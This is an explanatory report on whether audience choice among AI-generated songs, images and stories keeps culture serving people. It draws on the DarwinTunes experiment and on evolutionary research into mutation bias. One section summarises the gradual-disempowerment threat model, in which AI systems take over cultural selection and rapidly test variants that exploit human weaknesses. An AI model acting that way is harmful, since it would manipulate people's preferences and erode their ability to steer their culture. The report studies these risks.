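# Does human choice among AI-generated options keep culture serving people?

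## The claim that audience choice is enough

Cultural evolution is the study of how songs, stories, fashions, techniques and beliefs change as people copy some and let others die out. Its basic unit is the cultural variant, which is one version of a song, story, image, idea or practice that competes with other versions for people's attention and imitation.

*The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) opens with the example of ripped jeans. A few decades ago a torn knee might have suggested poverty. Punks made torn clothes a sign of revolt, and fast fashion later turned the rips into a look. Three steps, repeated many times, can produce a change like that. People wear jeans torn in different places and to different degrees (variation). Others copy some of these and ignore the rest, and shops reorder the cuts that sell (selection). The surviving look then passes to new people through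 friends, photographs and factory patterns (retention). *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a September 2026 review by Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, describes the same cycle as generating variants, evaluating them and transmitting the survivors.

Researchers disagree about how much selection shapes culture. What Jansson calls the "standard model" gives selection a major role, in which people copy the prestigious or the majority and variants spread accordingly. Cultural attraction theory gives it a smaller role. It holds that people rarely copy faithfully and instead rebuild what they saw or heard. Because they tend to rebuild it in similar ways, a story can drift toward a familiar shape without anyone choosing it.

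*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) recounts a 2023 argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that AI is changing variation, transmission and selection at once. Generative models, programs trained on large collections of human work, produce new variants. Chatbots pass culture on. Recommenders, the software that picks and orders the few items each user sees from a large catalogue, affect which variants people encounter.

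### Four premises and a conclusion

One reply to worries about AI-generated culture is the selection argument, that AI production of culture is harmless as long as humans still choose which works survive. On this view, writers and musicians have always produced far more than anyone remembers and the public keeps what it likes, so it shouldn't matter much if a machine wrote some of the candidates. The version below is reconstructed from writers who each defend a part of it.

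1. What spreads depends on what audiences pick, whoever or whatever made it.
2. Humans still do the picking.
3. What people pick serves their interests well enough.
4. The options people see include some worth picking.

Therefore, AI production of culture does no harm as long as people go on choosing.

All four conditions have to hold. If supply decides what spreads, people's picks make no difference. If software does the picking, the argument no longer applies. People also need something good in their choice set, meaning the options they actually see and can pick from, and enough judgment not to reliably pick what harms them.

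Research on false news offers credible support for the premise that audiences decide what spreads. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown, partly because demand limits how much misinformation people consume more than supply does. A larger supply therefore need not mean a larger audience. If the same holds for songs and novels, most of the added AI material would go unheard and unread.

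There is also evidence that people will adopt a good variant from a machine. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in one game became famous because AlphaGo had estimated the odds of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Human play afterwards became more novel and better, according to research that *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* cites. Youngblood and colleagues caution that the disruption to openings looks modest and short-lived when set against four centuries of recorded games. They also describe an experiment in which machine learners joined the first generation of a chain of people solving a problem. The machines had learned a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 in 600 people found alone, and it survived through four later generations made up only of humans.

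Go and problem-solving give clear feedback, though. A player who adopts a bad opening loses games and finds out. A listener who chooses a bad song gets no comparable feedback, so these results are better evidence that origin doesn't matter than that people choose well. The closest thing to a test for music is the DarwinTunes experiment, in which pleasant loops evolved from noise through listeners' ratings, without a composer.

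Even when audiences choose, how often they see each variant also matters. Suppose a shop displays ninety ripped pairs of jeans and ten plain ones, and shoppers are three times as likely to buy a plain pair they look at as a ripped one. If they look at every pair equally often, ripped jeans still outsell plain ones three to one. An observer who saw only the sales figures would conclude that shoppers prefer ripped jeans.

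### Who defends it

The fullest academic defence is *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026), which concerns "slop", the common name for cheap, mass-produced AI content. The paper starts from the claim that people want more content than humans can supply, in the sense that any one person would happily watch things that nobody makes because an audience of one or fifty can't repay the cost. Its example is a child who would love a video of his father dancing in his underwear. No studio will film it, and the father probably won't either. Economists call the balance between what consumers would gain from another product and what it costs to make "optimum product diversity", and near-zero production costs shift that balance a long way.

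Their other argument is that popular art dismissed by critics can later gain recognition. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed kitsch, the popular commercial art of his day, as a parasite on real culture. His examples included Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings. The songs are now called the Great American Songbook, and a museum is dedicated to Rockwell's work.

This supports the idea that AI can add options worth having, and gives some support to the idea that people's choices serve them. It falls well short of proving the whole selection argument, and Kommers and colleagues don't claim that it does. They list as an open question how slop will change the kind of content people want. They also note that a dictator could use slop to maintain popular support, in which case the slop would work as intended but harm the people who consume it.

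Other defenders attach conditions. *In defense of slop*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that whenever creation becomes easier, volume rises and average quality drops, because people no longer need to save the medium for their best ideas, but they also experiment far more. The essay calls for better discovery tools and for consumers who are "thoughtful" about what they watch. An article in Scientific American suggests that a flood of similar, mass-produced work may make original work stand out, so that audiences begin to demand more of it. The same article also describes harms to everyone else, such as having to doubt what one sees.

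Platforms make a version of this claim too. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote in his 2026 letter that the company had learned "not to impose any preconceived notions on the creator ecosystem", and pointed to once-odd formats, like watching strangers play video games, that became hits. Tubefilter's *Neal Mohan's 2026 letter to creators* (2026) quotes the passage and the plan that follows it to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content. That may well be good policy, but it means YouTube decides what counts as low quality before viewers choose, while also supplying AI creation tools. More than a million channels a day used those tools in December, according to YouTube (2026).

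### What "serving people" can mean

Much of the dispute is about what it means for culture to "serve" people. It could mean that people like what they pick, as when they click on it, watch to the end or give it five stars. It could mean that they endorse the pick on reflection, and would be glad, looking back over a month of viewing, to have spent it that way. Or it could mean that the pick makes their lives better, in health, knowledge, friendships or other ways, whether or not they notice.

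People often choose things that don't serve them, and writers on slop often use food to illustrate this. *In defense of slop* compares much of the coming content to junk food, tasty and unfulfilling. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't Responsible for Slop. We Are Doing It to Ourselves* makes the comparison with comfort food. It agrees that audiences are choosing, but blames them for increasingly choosing what amuses them over what challenges them. That position is awkward for defenders of the claim that audience choice is enough.

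The premise that people's choices serve them can mean that they get what they like or that their lives go better. The first is close to true by definition, particularly if the choice is the only measure of liking, so it proves very little. The second is a substantial claim, and clicks can't establish it. A defender of the selection argument has to avoid treating popularity as evidence that nobody is worse off.

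In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) argue against Kommers and colleagues that demand can't be the natural starting point of the analysis, because technology companies design their interfaces to manufacture it. They add that people form their preferences in communities and that social value is more than the sum of individual satisfactions. They also consider the dancing-father video a poor example of slop, because one child wants it for a clear joke, while Kommers and colleagues define slop as involving mass production and a lack of communicative intent. Nobody asked the father, and any objection he has matters to the conclusion, because a claim that something is harmless has to account for people who didn't choose it.

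The point about manufactured demand is right, but it needs a test that Nishal and colleagues don't supply, because nearly all taste is shaped by some influence. Jansson describes how the norms, goals and skills that people have already acquired filter what they take up next, which would make a love of opera as manufactured as a love of short videos. Some influences must be worse than others, and identifying them probably requires one of the more demanding senses of "serves". Nishal and colleagues themselves call for interviews and surveys on why people do or don't consume slop.

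Choices that serve each person can still hurt the group. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models this mathematically with two kinds of AI user. Some ask for suggestions but remain the main producers of their work, while others hand most of the work to the AI. When selection acts on individuals, those who hand the work over win out, even though they reduce cultural variance more. Users who keep doing the work preserve the variety their group needs for exploration, but they can prevail only when groups compete and the boundaries between them are strong. The model shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

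### Novelty and diversity

Whether people have anything worth choosing depends partly on how varied the options are. Two measures of variety are easy to confuse. Novelty is how unusual an item is compared with what came before, and diversity is how much the items in a collection differ from one another. Youngblood and colleagues think much of the disagreement over AI and creativity comes from treating the two as one.

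In a brainstorming study in their review, participants had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. People working without help produced only unique ideas. Among the ideas people had with ChatGPT, 94% shared overlapping concepts, and nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". A judge who saw only one of those nine toys might have thought it inventive. Youngblood and colleagues attribute the overlap to everyone drawing from the same distribution, so that each draw landed near its densest region. In another study they cite, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but the group's ideas as a whole were less varied.

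Cultural narrowing is a problem for the claim that audience choice is enough, because people pick items one at a time and are never offered a choice between a varied literature and a uniform one. Narrowing isn't inevitable, though. In chains where each participant selected and rewrote a neighbour's story, groups made up only of AI were the most diverse at first, but mixed groups of people and AI became more diverse over successive generations.

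Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a bleaker result, in which an image system converged on bland stock pictures through repeated use alone, with no retraining. Nobody was selecting images in that experiment, so it can't show that selection fails. The article's more relevant point is that even when people stay involved, they often choose from AI-generated options.

### The case from gradual disempowerment

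Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the most developed opposing case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover by AI. They distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit alignment. By implicit alignment they mean that social systems have tended to suit people because those systems could not run without people. The claim that audience choice is enough relies on explicit control alone.

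In Kulveit and colleagues' account, culture stayed tied to human interests implicitly, because humans had to make it, carry it and pass it on. A practice that ruined its followers would tend to lose them. Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026), which builds on their work, calls this dependence a weak but real guardrail. This matters for the premise that people's choices serve them well enough. If culture has served people tolerably so far, that may be partly because humans also made it and passed it on. In that case, its past success is a poor guide to a world where humans only choose.

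Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI can create variants, spread them and select among them, which challenges the premise that humans still do the selecting. Sahoo calls AI's takeover of selection "selection displacement", in which people still consume culture but lose any real say over which variants get a chance. People can also lose that say in two less obvious ways. Youngblood and colleagues observe that when many people use one model both to propose ideas and to rank them, their selection pressures become correlated, so a million people's choices may reflect far fewer independent judgments. The second is that people tend to favor whatever looks common, and a feed that keeps repeating a marginal view can make it look like the majority's.

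People also have some influence over AI. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that people select among AI systems by rating their outputs during training and by favouring one product over another. But they add that algorithms which filter content shape people's preferences as well as responding to them, so people choose among AI systems using preferences that those systems have partly shaped.

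Kulveit and colleagues treat speed as a separate danger, one that remains even if selection stays entirely human-centred. The faster a system can generate variants and test them on people, the sooner it finds the ones that exploit a weakness, and the less time a society has to learn to resist them. A commenter on *In defense of slop* describes a channel posting about ten AI-made videos a day, mostly fake recaps of *Simpsons* episodes. Of probably more than a thousand uploads, nearly all flopped, but occasionally one drew hundreds of thousands of views. This is one person's anecdote, but if the views were genuine, human choices produced every hit. Speed is therefore a reason to doubt that what people choose serves them, even when people are still the ones choosing.

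Their last objection is to the conclusion. Human-oriented culture could flourish and give people plenty to enjoy while they lose the ability to steer it. All four premises could then be true, at least if "serves people" means "is liked by people", and something of value would still be lost. Whether that loss is a harm depends on whether people have an interest in directing their culture beyond their interest in enjoying it. Anyone who thinks a community should be able to notice that it has taken a wrong turn, and change course, has reason to think they do.

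Sahoo goes further and argues that people would not notice the loss. Culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so a drift away from their interests would feel like an ordinary change in what they want. If so, audience satisfaction doesn't prove that culture still serves people. The thesis is also hard to test, since contented audiences are consistent with both the thesis and its denial. Sahoo's evidence is thin in places (the claim that recommenders have already shifted elections rests on a single citation from 2014). The proposed remedy, an index that includes the share of curation decisions humans make, has not yet produced a figure, but it at least doesn't depend on asking people whether they are happy. Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms and where they could lead, and finding out how far any of them already operates requires evidence from particular cases.

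This report uses ten cases to test how much people's choices decided each outcome and how much the outcome depended on whoever supplied, filtered, ordered or preset the options. The cases range from music bred by listener ratings to editors who choose by standards they can state and defend.

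## Music bred by listeners in the DarwinTunes experiment

The best evidence that audiences can shape culture just by choosing comes from DarwinTunes, a program that bred new eight-second loops of sound from the ones website visitors rated highest. *Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports that over 2,513 generations, ratings from 6,931 people turned noise into something like dance music, without anyone composing it.

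Composers, performers and listeners all change ordinary music at once, so it is hard to tell how much the listeners contribute. DarwinTunes removed the composers and performers. Team member Bob MacCallum, a specialist in mosquito genetics, told Inside Science that the team wanted to "quantify the consumer or listener's creative role" and had no particular interest in doing a composer's job.

### Breeding the loops

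Each loop came from a short computer program that acted as its genome. Its tree-shaped code determined which notes sounded, when, and on what instrument. The researchers fixed the tempo, metre and tuning. According to New Atlas, they also ruled out ready-made sounds such as piano, guitar and drums because these carry cultural and emotional associations, so the loops used plain computer tones. The researchers started from two random programs nicknamed Adam and Eve and let the descendants mix and mutate for 100 generations before anyone rated the loops.

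Then listeners took over. The procedure, as Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* and the project's own page, OpenEvo's *Darwin Tunes*, explain it, went like this:

1. A visitor heard loops drawn at random from a population of 100 and scored each on a five-point scale, from "I can't stand it" to "I love it".
2. Once a batch of 20 loops had scores, the software kept the ten highest and deleted the rest.
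3. The ten survivors paired off. For each pair, the software exchanged code between the two parents and added random mutations, until the five pairs had produced 20 new loops.
4. The parents died, and the new loops took the places of the old batch.

DarwinTunes listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops, according to Inside Science. That is fewer than two ratings per loop and about twelve per listener, so one person's mood could decide whether a loop left any descendants. The loops improved anyway, so weak and noisy preferences evidently add up over enough generations.

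Ratings collected during the experiment can't show that improvement, though, because each visitor heard only loops from around the same generation. A visitor at generation 2,000 might have given the best loops four points, just as an earlier visitor gave four points to the least grating noise. The researchers therefore used a method from experiments on bacteria, in which biologists compare descendants directly with their ancestors. They sampled 2,000 of the more than 50,000 loops that had existed and asked people to rate them afresh, with loops from different generations side by side.

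Average appeal climbed steeply for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off for the remaining 1,900 or so. The team also used music-analysis software to measure the clarity of the loops' chords and the complexity of their rhythms. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that both traits were associated with higher appeal and stopped rising at about the same time as appeal. A journalist wrote in Boing Boing's *Listen to Darwintunes* (2016) that the loops at generation 100 sounded like children playing with water-filled bottles. Chords appeared by generation 500, and melody and rhythm by generation 1,000.

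The 100 generations without ratings serve as a rough control for the listeners' influence. The same software mixed and mutated the same kind of code, and the result was still noise. The control is rough because the climb in appeal with ratings took several times as many generations, but the noise makes it unlikely that the software was drifting toward music by itself.

However, some of what sounds musical in the loops, such as the steady beat, came from the experiment's design rather than from listeners. Listeners also brought their own tastes. Armand Leroi, the evolutionary biologist on the team, told Scientific American he wouldn't be surprised if "a whole lot of little ravers" had bred the electronic dance music they already liked. According to an article in The Conversation, the chord-detection software leans toward Western popular music, as the raters did. The two measures of progress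 therefore aren't fully independent, and some of the improvement they record is probably growing resemblance to Western pop.

### Why progress stopped

For three-quarters of the experiment, people went on choosing and the music got no better. To find out why, the researchers used the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to split any evolutionary change into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying:

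**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄**

The symbols, applied to loops, mean the following.

- z is a parent loop's value on some trait, such as its appeal on the five-point scale. z̄ is the average over all the parents, and Δz̄ is the daughters' average minus the parents' average.
- w is a loop's fitness, meaning its number of daughters, and w̄ is the average number of daughters per loop.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and appeal. It is positive when more appealing loops have more daughters. This is the selection term.
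- Δz (without the bar) is the average appeal of one loop's daughters minus the loop's own appeal. E(wΔz) is the average of w times Δz over all the parents, so loops with more daughters count for more. This is the transmission term, and it is negative when daughters tend to be worse than their parents.

The equation is true by definition. Nettle (2020) stresses in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that it can't predict the next generation and only describes a change that has already happened. That description is still useful because it can show whether a lack of change comes from listeners who don't care what they hear or from copying that undoes the effect of their choices.

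Take three loops, and suppose for simplicity that each daughter has one parent. Listeners like loop C best and loop A least.

| Loop | Appeal (z) | Daughters (w) | Appeal of daughters | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | none | none |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 and 2 | −1 |

The parents' average appeal is 3, and they have an average of one daughter each. The covariance is the average of w times z, which is (0 + 3 + 8)/3, minus the product of the two averages, which is 3, giving +2/3. With perfect copying, the daughters would score 3, 4 and 4, and average appeal would rise by 2/3.

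Copying isn't perfect, though. One of C's daughters scored only 2, so C's daughters average 3, one point below their mother. The transmission term is (1 × 0 + 2 × −1)/3, or −2/3, which cancels the selection term. Loop A has no daughters and so no Δz, an under-appreciated complication that *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* discusses, but this doesn't affect the result because A's weight is zero.

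The daughters score 2, 3 and 4, just as their parents did. Listeners can keep picking their favourites in every later round and the average may never change, so someone who looked only at the averages would think nobody was choosing.

MacCallum and colleagues write that the plateau in DarwinTunes was "mostly attributable to a decrease in the fidelity of transmission". They also tested whether the loops had become as good as such loops can get. They estimated the combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity that listeners would like most, and found that the loops had not reached it.

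Copying got worse even though the software went on working in the same way, probably because random changes do more damage to good loops. Changing a note at random in a burst of noise leaves a burst of noise, but in a chord sequence it usually produces a wrong note. Scientific American reports that the researchers considered two explanations, this sensitivity to mutation and recombination, which is the mixing of two parents' code. A daughter loop can inherit its bass line from one parent and its chords from the other, and a bass line that works with one set of chords may clash with another.

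In a commentary accompanying the paper, Chris Adami focused on recombination. According to BEACON, a research centre for the study of evolution, he argued that rhythmic complexity and chord clarity were highly correlated, and that sexual reproduction was probably breaking up combinations that worked well together. Biologists call it epistasis when one gene's effect depends on which others are present. Adami also thought the experiment might reveal little about how music evolves in human societies. He valued it more for what it shows about evolution in general, including the evolution of drug resistance in HIV.

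The researchers planned to try to improve the music further. Leroi wanted to "fiddle with the mutation rates" and with recombination. Science News' *The descent of music* describes plans for more realistic variation and more users, which MacCallum thought might lead to a new plateau. The loops kept evolving past generation 8,000, where Boing Boing's writer found them "simple and magical". One writer's opinion can't replace a blind comparison with generation 600, so it remains unclear whether the loops got any better.

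The experiment as a whole supports the selection argument, but the plateau complicates it. The listeners kept choosing freely, and nothing about them explains the plateau. A property of the software that supplied the loops limited what their choices could achieve.

### The objection about random mutation

Six months after the paper appeared, Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012) published a short reply, *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*. They welcome the attention to listeners, which they say others have often overlooked, but object to the assumption that variation is rare and random. That assumption is a good approximation for genes, but people often rebuild what they copy to fit their own habits of mind, as cultural attraction theory holds. Selection explains less of the outcome the more often people do this and the more their changes go in the same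 direction.

Claidière and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment by Kirby and others in which participants learned an artificial language, and what each produced became the material for the next learner. Nobody chose between languages, yet over successive learners the languages acquired basic properties of real ones. Claidière and colleagues call this "strikingly similar" to DarwinTunes.

A 2022 editorial, *Songs and Signs*, describes a musical parallel in which Verhoef and Ravignani passed sets of slide-whistle sounds down chains of participants. The sounds came to share features that researchers have proposed as universals of melody. Taken together, copying errors in such chains tend to shift what is copied toward what people find natural.

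Leroi, MacCallum and colleagues (2012) explain in *Reply to Claidière et al* that they set out to isolate one element of the process, consumer selection, so they had a computer algorithm generate the variation. In the title, they add that the role of psychological bias "depends on the kind of culture". Both points seem partly right. Memory can greatly reshape a folk song that people learn by ear, while a recording passes from one listener to the next unchanged. But isolating listeners' choices shows that choice can turn noise into music, and leaves open how much existing music came about that way.

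Nettle shows how hard it is to tell from results alone whether people's preferences caused a cultural change. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous one, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. Predictable songs are easier to learn and sing, so a trend toward them looks like good design. In one version, learners preferred teachers with predictable songs, and songs became more predictable. In another, learners picked teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something obvious, and songs became more predictable at about the same rate. In the last version, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs, but songs still became more predictable because learners simplified them by more than their choice of teacher had raised the complexity.

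Nettle cites MacCallum and colleagues as researchers who assume that a steady trend must come from selection. That seems unfair to the experiment, since they recorded which loops people rated highly and which ones bred, and used the Price equation themselves. The criticism applies better to anyone who takes DarwinTunes as proof that listeners' choices made popular music what it is.

The DarwinTunes paper, as Scientific American reports it, says that composers and musicians are responsible for much of music's development and that social groups influence how individuals rate it. Leroi sometimes makes a stronger claim for listeners' role. In The World's *Out of random noise, scientists use consumer choice to create musical masterworks* (2013), he calls public choice a creative force in its own right, and the psychologist Daniel Levitin objects that musicians also shape what audiences like.

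### From random mutation to AI generators

A generative model has learned which notes and sounds tend to go together, so its changes to a song aren't random, and it can make many at once and still produce something coherent. In this respect it is closer to the human learners in Claidière and colleagues' letter than to the DarwinTunes software.

A trained model probably copies music more faithfully than blind recombination does. If a listener likes a loop and asks for another with a busier drum part, the model has a fair chance of leaving the chords intact, where recombination might have wrecked them. The plateau may be specific to random mutation, and listeners choosing among a model's outputs could get well past it.

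The same term of the equation could work against listeners if a trained model produced the variations. Random mutation could cancel what listeners gained, but it didn't favour any particular kind of music, as a trained model does. Suppose listeners consistently favour strange songs, and the model's variations on a strange song come out slightly more ordinary than the original. If the model's effect is stronger than that of the listeners' preference, music becomes more ordinary even though every vote goes to the strangest song available, much as Nettle's singers ended up with simple songs while admiring complicated ones. Whether the effect is that strong in real models has to be tested. Evolutionary biologists have studied how far a biased supply of mutations can steer a population. Users of the image site Artbreeder, who cross pictures with the help of a trained model, are closer to this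 situation than DarwinTunes' visitors were.

DarwinTunes also gave listeners a power that audiences rarely have, because only their ratings decided which loops in a batch bred. The site had no recommender and served loops at random, so a good loop didn't need luck, marketing or a place near the top of a page to be heard. On a streaming service, a song's number of plays depends partly on how often the service offers it, so plays there are weaker evidence of preference than ratings were in DarwinTunes.

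Even so, volunteers could rate only what the site served them. Ten of every 20 loops bred even if the whole batch was dreadful, so a loop's survival showed only that listeners preferred it to others in its batch. The same is true of any market in which something has to come top. The music in DarwinTunes improved because the experiment ran for hundreds of rounds and each one built on the last. A reader who picks the least bad of five machine-written thrillers can't count on similar improvement unless somebody uses that pick to make better thrillers.

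The software optimized one number, immediate liking, for four-bar clips. Leroi found the results danceable but said "you don't want to listen to them all night". In *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, Sinclair, Ursell and colleagues (2022) doubt that any single measure of aesthetic value could show music improving over time, since a piece of death metal can be intensely satisfying to one listener and torture to another. Averaging makes this worse, because a loop that one visitor loves and another can't stand scores 3 and loses to a loop that both find fairly pleasant. DarwinTunes therefore supports only the weakest form of the premise that what people pick serves them, which is that they get more of what most of them like at first hearing.

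Levitin's objection may matter most for AI. The DarwinTunes population contained no human music, but the people rating it had grown up with plenty. Their sense of a good chord came from songs other people had written, so human musicians influenced the loops indirectly, through the listeners' taste. Listeners who grew up mostly on generated music would have different tastes, formed partly by the generators. The experiment can't show where their choices would lead, because all its listeners learned to like music before the software made any.

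## How biased mutation steers evolution despite selection

The mutations in DarwinTunes favoured no particular kind of music. In living things, by contrast, some changes to DNA happen several times as often as others, whether or not they help the organism. This is biased variation, in which some kinds of variant arise far more often than others, whatever selection favours. A music generator would also show this bias if it produced ten soft ballads for every free-jazz piece, whatever listeners wanted. Biologists have argued for nearly a century about whether such a bias can change the direction of evolution, given that selection determines what survives.

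### Fisher and Haldane's answer

For most of the twentieth century, biologists accepted that biased mutation could not steer evolution when selection opposed it. R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two founders of the mathematical theory of evolution, reached this conclusion around 1930 by comparing the strength of mutation and selection. Suppose mutation keeps turning good copies of a gene into bad ones, converting a small fraction u of the copies each generation. Selection removes a fraction s of the bad copies, where s is the disadvantage of carrying one. If bad copies make up a fraction f of the total, selection removes s × f of the total each generation. The two processes balance when u = s × f, which gives **f = u/s**.

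With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and a disadvantage of 1%, the bad version settles at 1 copy in 1,000, so it stays rare even though mutation keeps producing it. Disadvantages of that size seemed ordinary and mutation rates were far lower, so Fisher dismissed every theory that gave mutation "a power of directing the course of evolution". In *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, Stoltzfus (2018) traces how leading biologists repeated the argument for decades. It appealed to them partly because they could settle the matter with one equation and a few known rates, without studying how particular species had evolved.

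The selection argument about AI and culture has a similar structure. The stream of machine-made songs corresponds to u, and listeners' rejection of them to s. Songs that listeners reliably reject stay marginal however many arrive. This reasoning holds for a surplus of things people dislike, but it doesn't cover a surplus of decent songs when better ones are rare.

### The odds that one variant beats another

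Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, pointed out that the older argument assumes both versions of the gene are already present. In that case, mutation only changes how common each version is, and its effect is weak. But a version has to appear before selection can favour it, and a bias in which versions appear can matter even when mutation rates are tiny.

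Suppose a population could improve in either of two ways, A or B. For A to take over, a copy of it must first arise by mutation and then avoid dying out by chance. Most new copies die out this way, even when they help. Haldane showed that a new copy with an advantage s takes over with probability about 2s, so a copy with a 1% advantage disappears about 98% of the time.

In a population of N individuals, each with two copies of the gene, new A copies arise at a rate of 2N × u(A) per generation. Each has a probability π(A) of taking over, so A takes over at a rate of 2N × u(A) × π(A). The same goes for B. If mutations are so rare that one variant finishes spreading before the other gets started, the odds that A rather than B takes over are the ratio of the two rates:

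**odds of A over B = [2N × u(A) × π(A)] / [2N × u(B) × π(B)] = [u(A)/u(B)] × [π(A)/π(B)]**

The population size cancels, leaving the ratio of the rates of appearance times the ratio of the chances of spreading. Doubling how often A appears therefore has exactly the same effect as doubling its chance of spreading.

If A appears ten times as often as B, but B is twice as likely to spread once it appears, the odds are 10 × 1/2, or five to one, in favor of A, even though B is better. For example, suppose musicians release 1,000 songs of type A and 100 of type B each year. An A song has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching on, and a B song has a 2 in 1,000 chance. There will be about one A hit a year and one B hit every five years. Ripped jeans outsold the plain ones shoppers preferred for the same reason.

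Stoltzfus checked the formula with simulated populations of 100 to a million. The better variant had a 2% advantage and the other a 1% advantage, but mutation produced the weaker one up to 1,000 times as often. In populations of 100 and 1,000, the results closely followed the formula. In larger populations, the mutation bias had less effect than the formula predicts but still influenced the outcome.

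He also varied the strength of selection 200-fold while keeping one variant twice as advantageous as the other, and the odds hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the view that mutation and selection are opposing forces, since stronger selection should then have overcome the mutation bias.

### When selection wins anyway

The formula depends on variants arriving one at a time. Stoltzfus explains this with two restaurants. At a sushi conveyor where salmon comes past five times as often as tuna, a diner who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon, because she takes or refuses each dish as it passes instead of choosing between them. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a diner who prefers cherry takes cherry every time. The larger share of apple pies would change her choice only if there were no cherry pie.

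When the simulations started with both variants already present at 0.5% each, mutation bias had essentially no effect, because differences in selective advantage compound. A variant with a 2% advantage gains about 1% per generation on a rival with a 1% advantage, so it makes up a tenfold head start in fewer than 250 generations. A twofold difference in advantage only doubles the odds when variants arrive separately, but it is close to decisive when they compete directly.

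*Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) reviews simulations in which mutation has less influence on evolution as new mutations become more frequent. The number β measures this influence. It is 1 when changes take over in proportion to the rates at which they arise, and 0 when those rates make no difference. β was close to 1 when the population produced about one new mutation every 10,000 generations. Most of its fall towards 0 came as the supply rose from one every 100 generations to one per generation.

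A larger supply can therefore strengthen selection, which supports the selection argument. If AI keeps every kind of song always available, listeners who prefer B can have B, even if A outnumbers it ten to one. But they have to compare the songs first, which limits selection because nobody hears a whole catalogue.

Suppose a listener always picks a B song when she sees one, and a service shows her songs drawn at random from a catalogue with ten A songs for every B song. If it shows her one song at a time, she hears a B song 9% of the time. If it shows her ten at once, she finds at least one B song 61% of the time, and with fifty, 99%. Her preference therefore has more effect when she can compare more songs, but making the catalogue a hundred times larger with the same mix changes none of these figures.

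The buffet example also depends on cherry pie being a single option that only has to appear once. Cano and colleagues note that in a model with unlimited possible beneficial mutations, mutation bias matters at any level of supply. Songs are closer to this model, since no two are the same. If A songs and B songs are equally good on average and equally variable, and there are ten times as many A songs, the best song of the year will be an A song ten times out of eleven, even if a critic listens to all of them.

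Whether people's choices correct the bias in the long run depends on whether they can reach the best variants through a series of small improvements. Stoltzfus imagines a blind robot climbing a mountain, testing handholds more often on its left and moving only when a hold takes it higher. On a smooth dome it curves left but still reaches the summit, while on a jagged range it gets stuck on a peak to the left of where it began. Music is probably more like the jagged range, because music partway between two good styles often sounds worse than either.

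### Evidence from parallel adaptation

The most direct test is to change the mutation bias and see whether evolution changes with it. Couce and colleagues, whose experiment appears in the 2023 review, exposed 192 lines of the bacterium *E. coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. Some lines came from strains with defects that make particular DNA changes more common, and each of these strains tended to become resistant through the changes its own defect made more common.

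Horton and colleagues studied two strains of another bacterium that had lost the ability to move. One strain adapted through the same single mutation more than 95% of the time, while the other adapted through mutations in many different genes. The difference was caused by a hotspot, a stretch of DNA especially prone to one mutation. The first strain stopped relying on that mutation when the researchers removed the hotspot, and the second strain began relying on it when they added one.

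A study of antibiotic resistance in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* comes close to testing the formula. MacLean and colleagues measured mutation rates for 11 resistance mutations and found a 30-fold range, while the estimated chances of spreading differed only about twofold. The formula predicts that mutation rate should largely determine which of these mutations turn up most often, and it did. The two most frequent mutations were in the middle of the range for fitness. Eleven mutations is a small sample, though, and Cano and colleagues know of no comparable dataset.

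Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017) ran a broader test in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, collecting cases in which the same beneficial change had evolved independently at least twice. They compared two kinds of DNA change, transitions and transversions. Each DNA letter can undergo one transition and two transversions, so if mutation rates didn't matter, there would be about one transition for every two transversions. Mutation typically produces transitions at two to four times that ratio.

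In laboratory experiments, the researchers found 304 transitions and 85 transversions, about seven times the expected ratio. In natural cases, such as insects evolving resistance to insecticides and birds adapting to altitude, they found 132 transitions and 99 transversions, more than two and a half times the expected ratio. One experiment on a virus supplied 223 of the 389 laboratory cases, so the sevenfold figure may not be typical. The smaller natural figure comes from ten different systems, including snakes, grasses and HIV.

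The excess of transitions might have other causes. Transitions could be more beneficial than other mutations. Laboratory measurements show hardly any difference overall, but Stoltzfus and McCandlish concede that the measurements can't rule out a difference among the rare beneficial mutations. Some of the changes might also not be adaptive. But to explain the laboratory result, about 33 of the 63 distinct changes would have to be wrongly counted as adaptive, which is implausible. For the natural cases, about 14 of 55 would have to be, which is less implausible, although each of those changes has its own genetic or experimental support.

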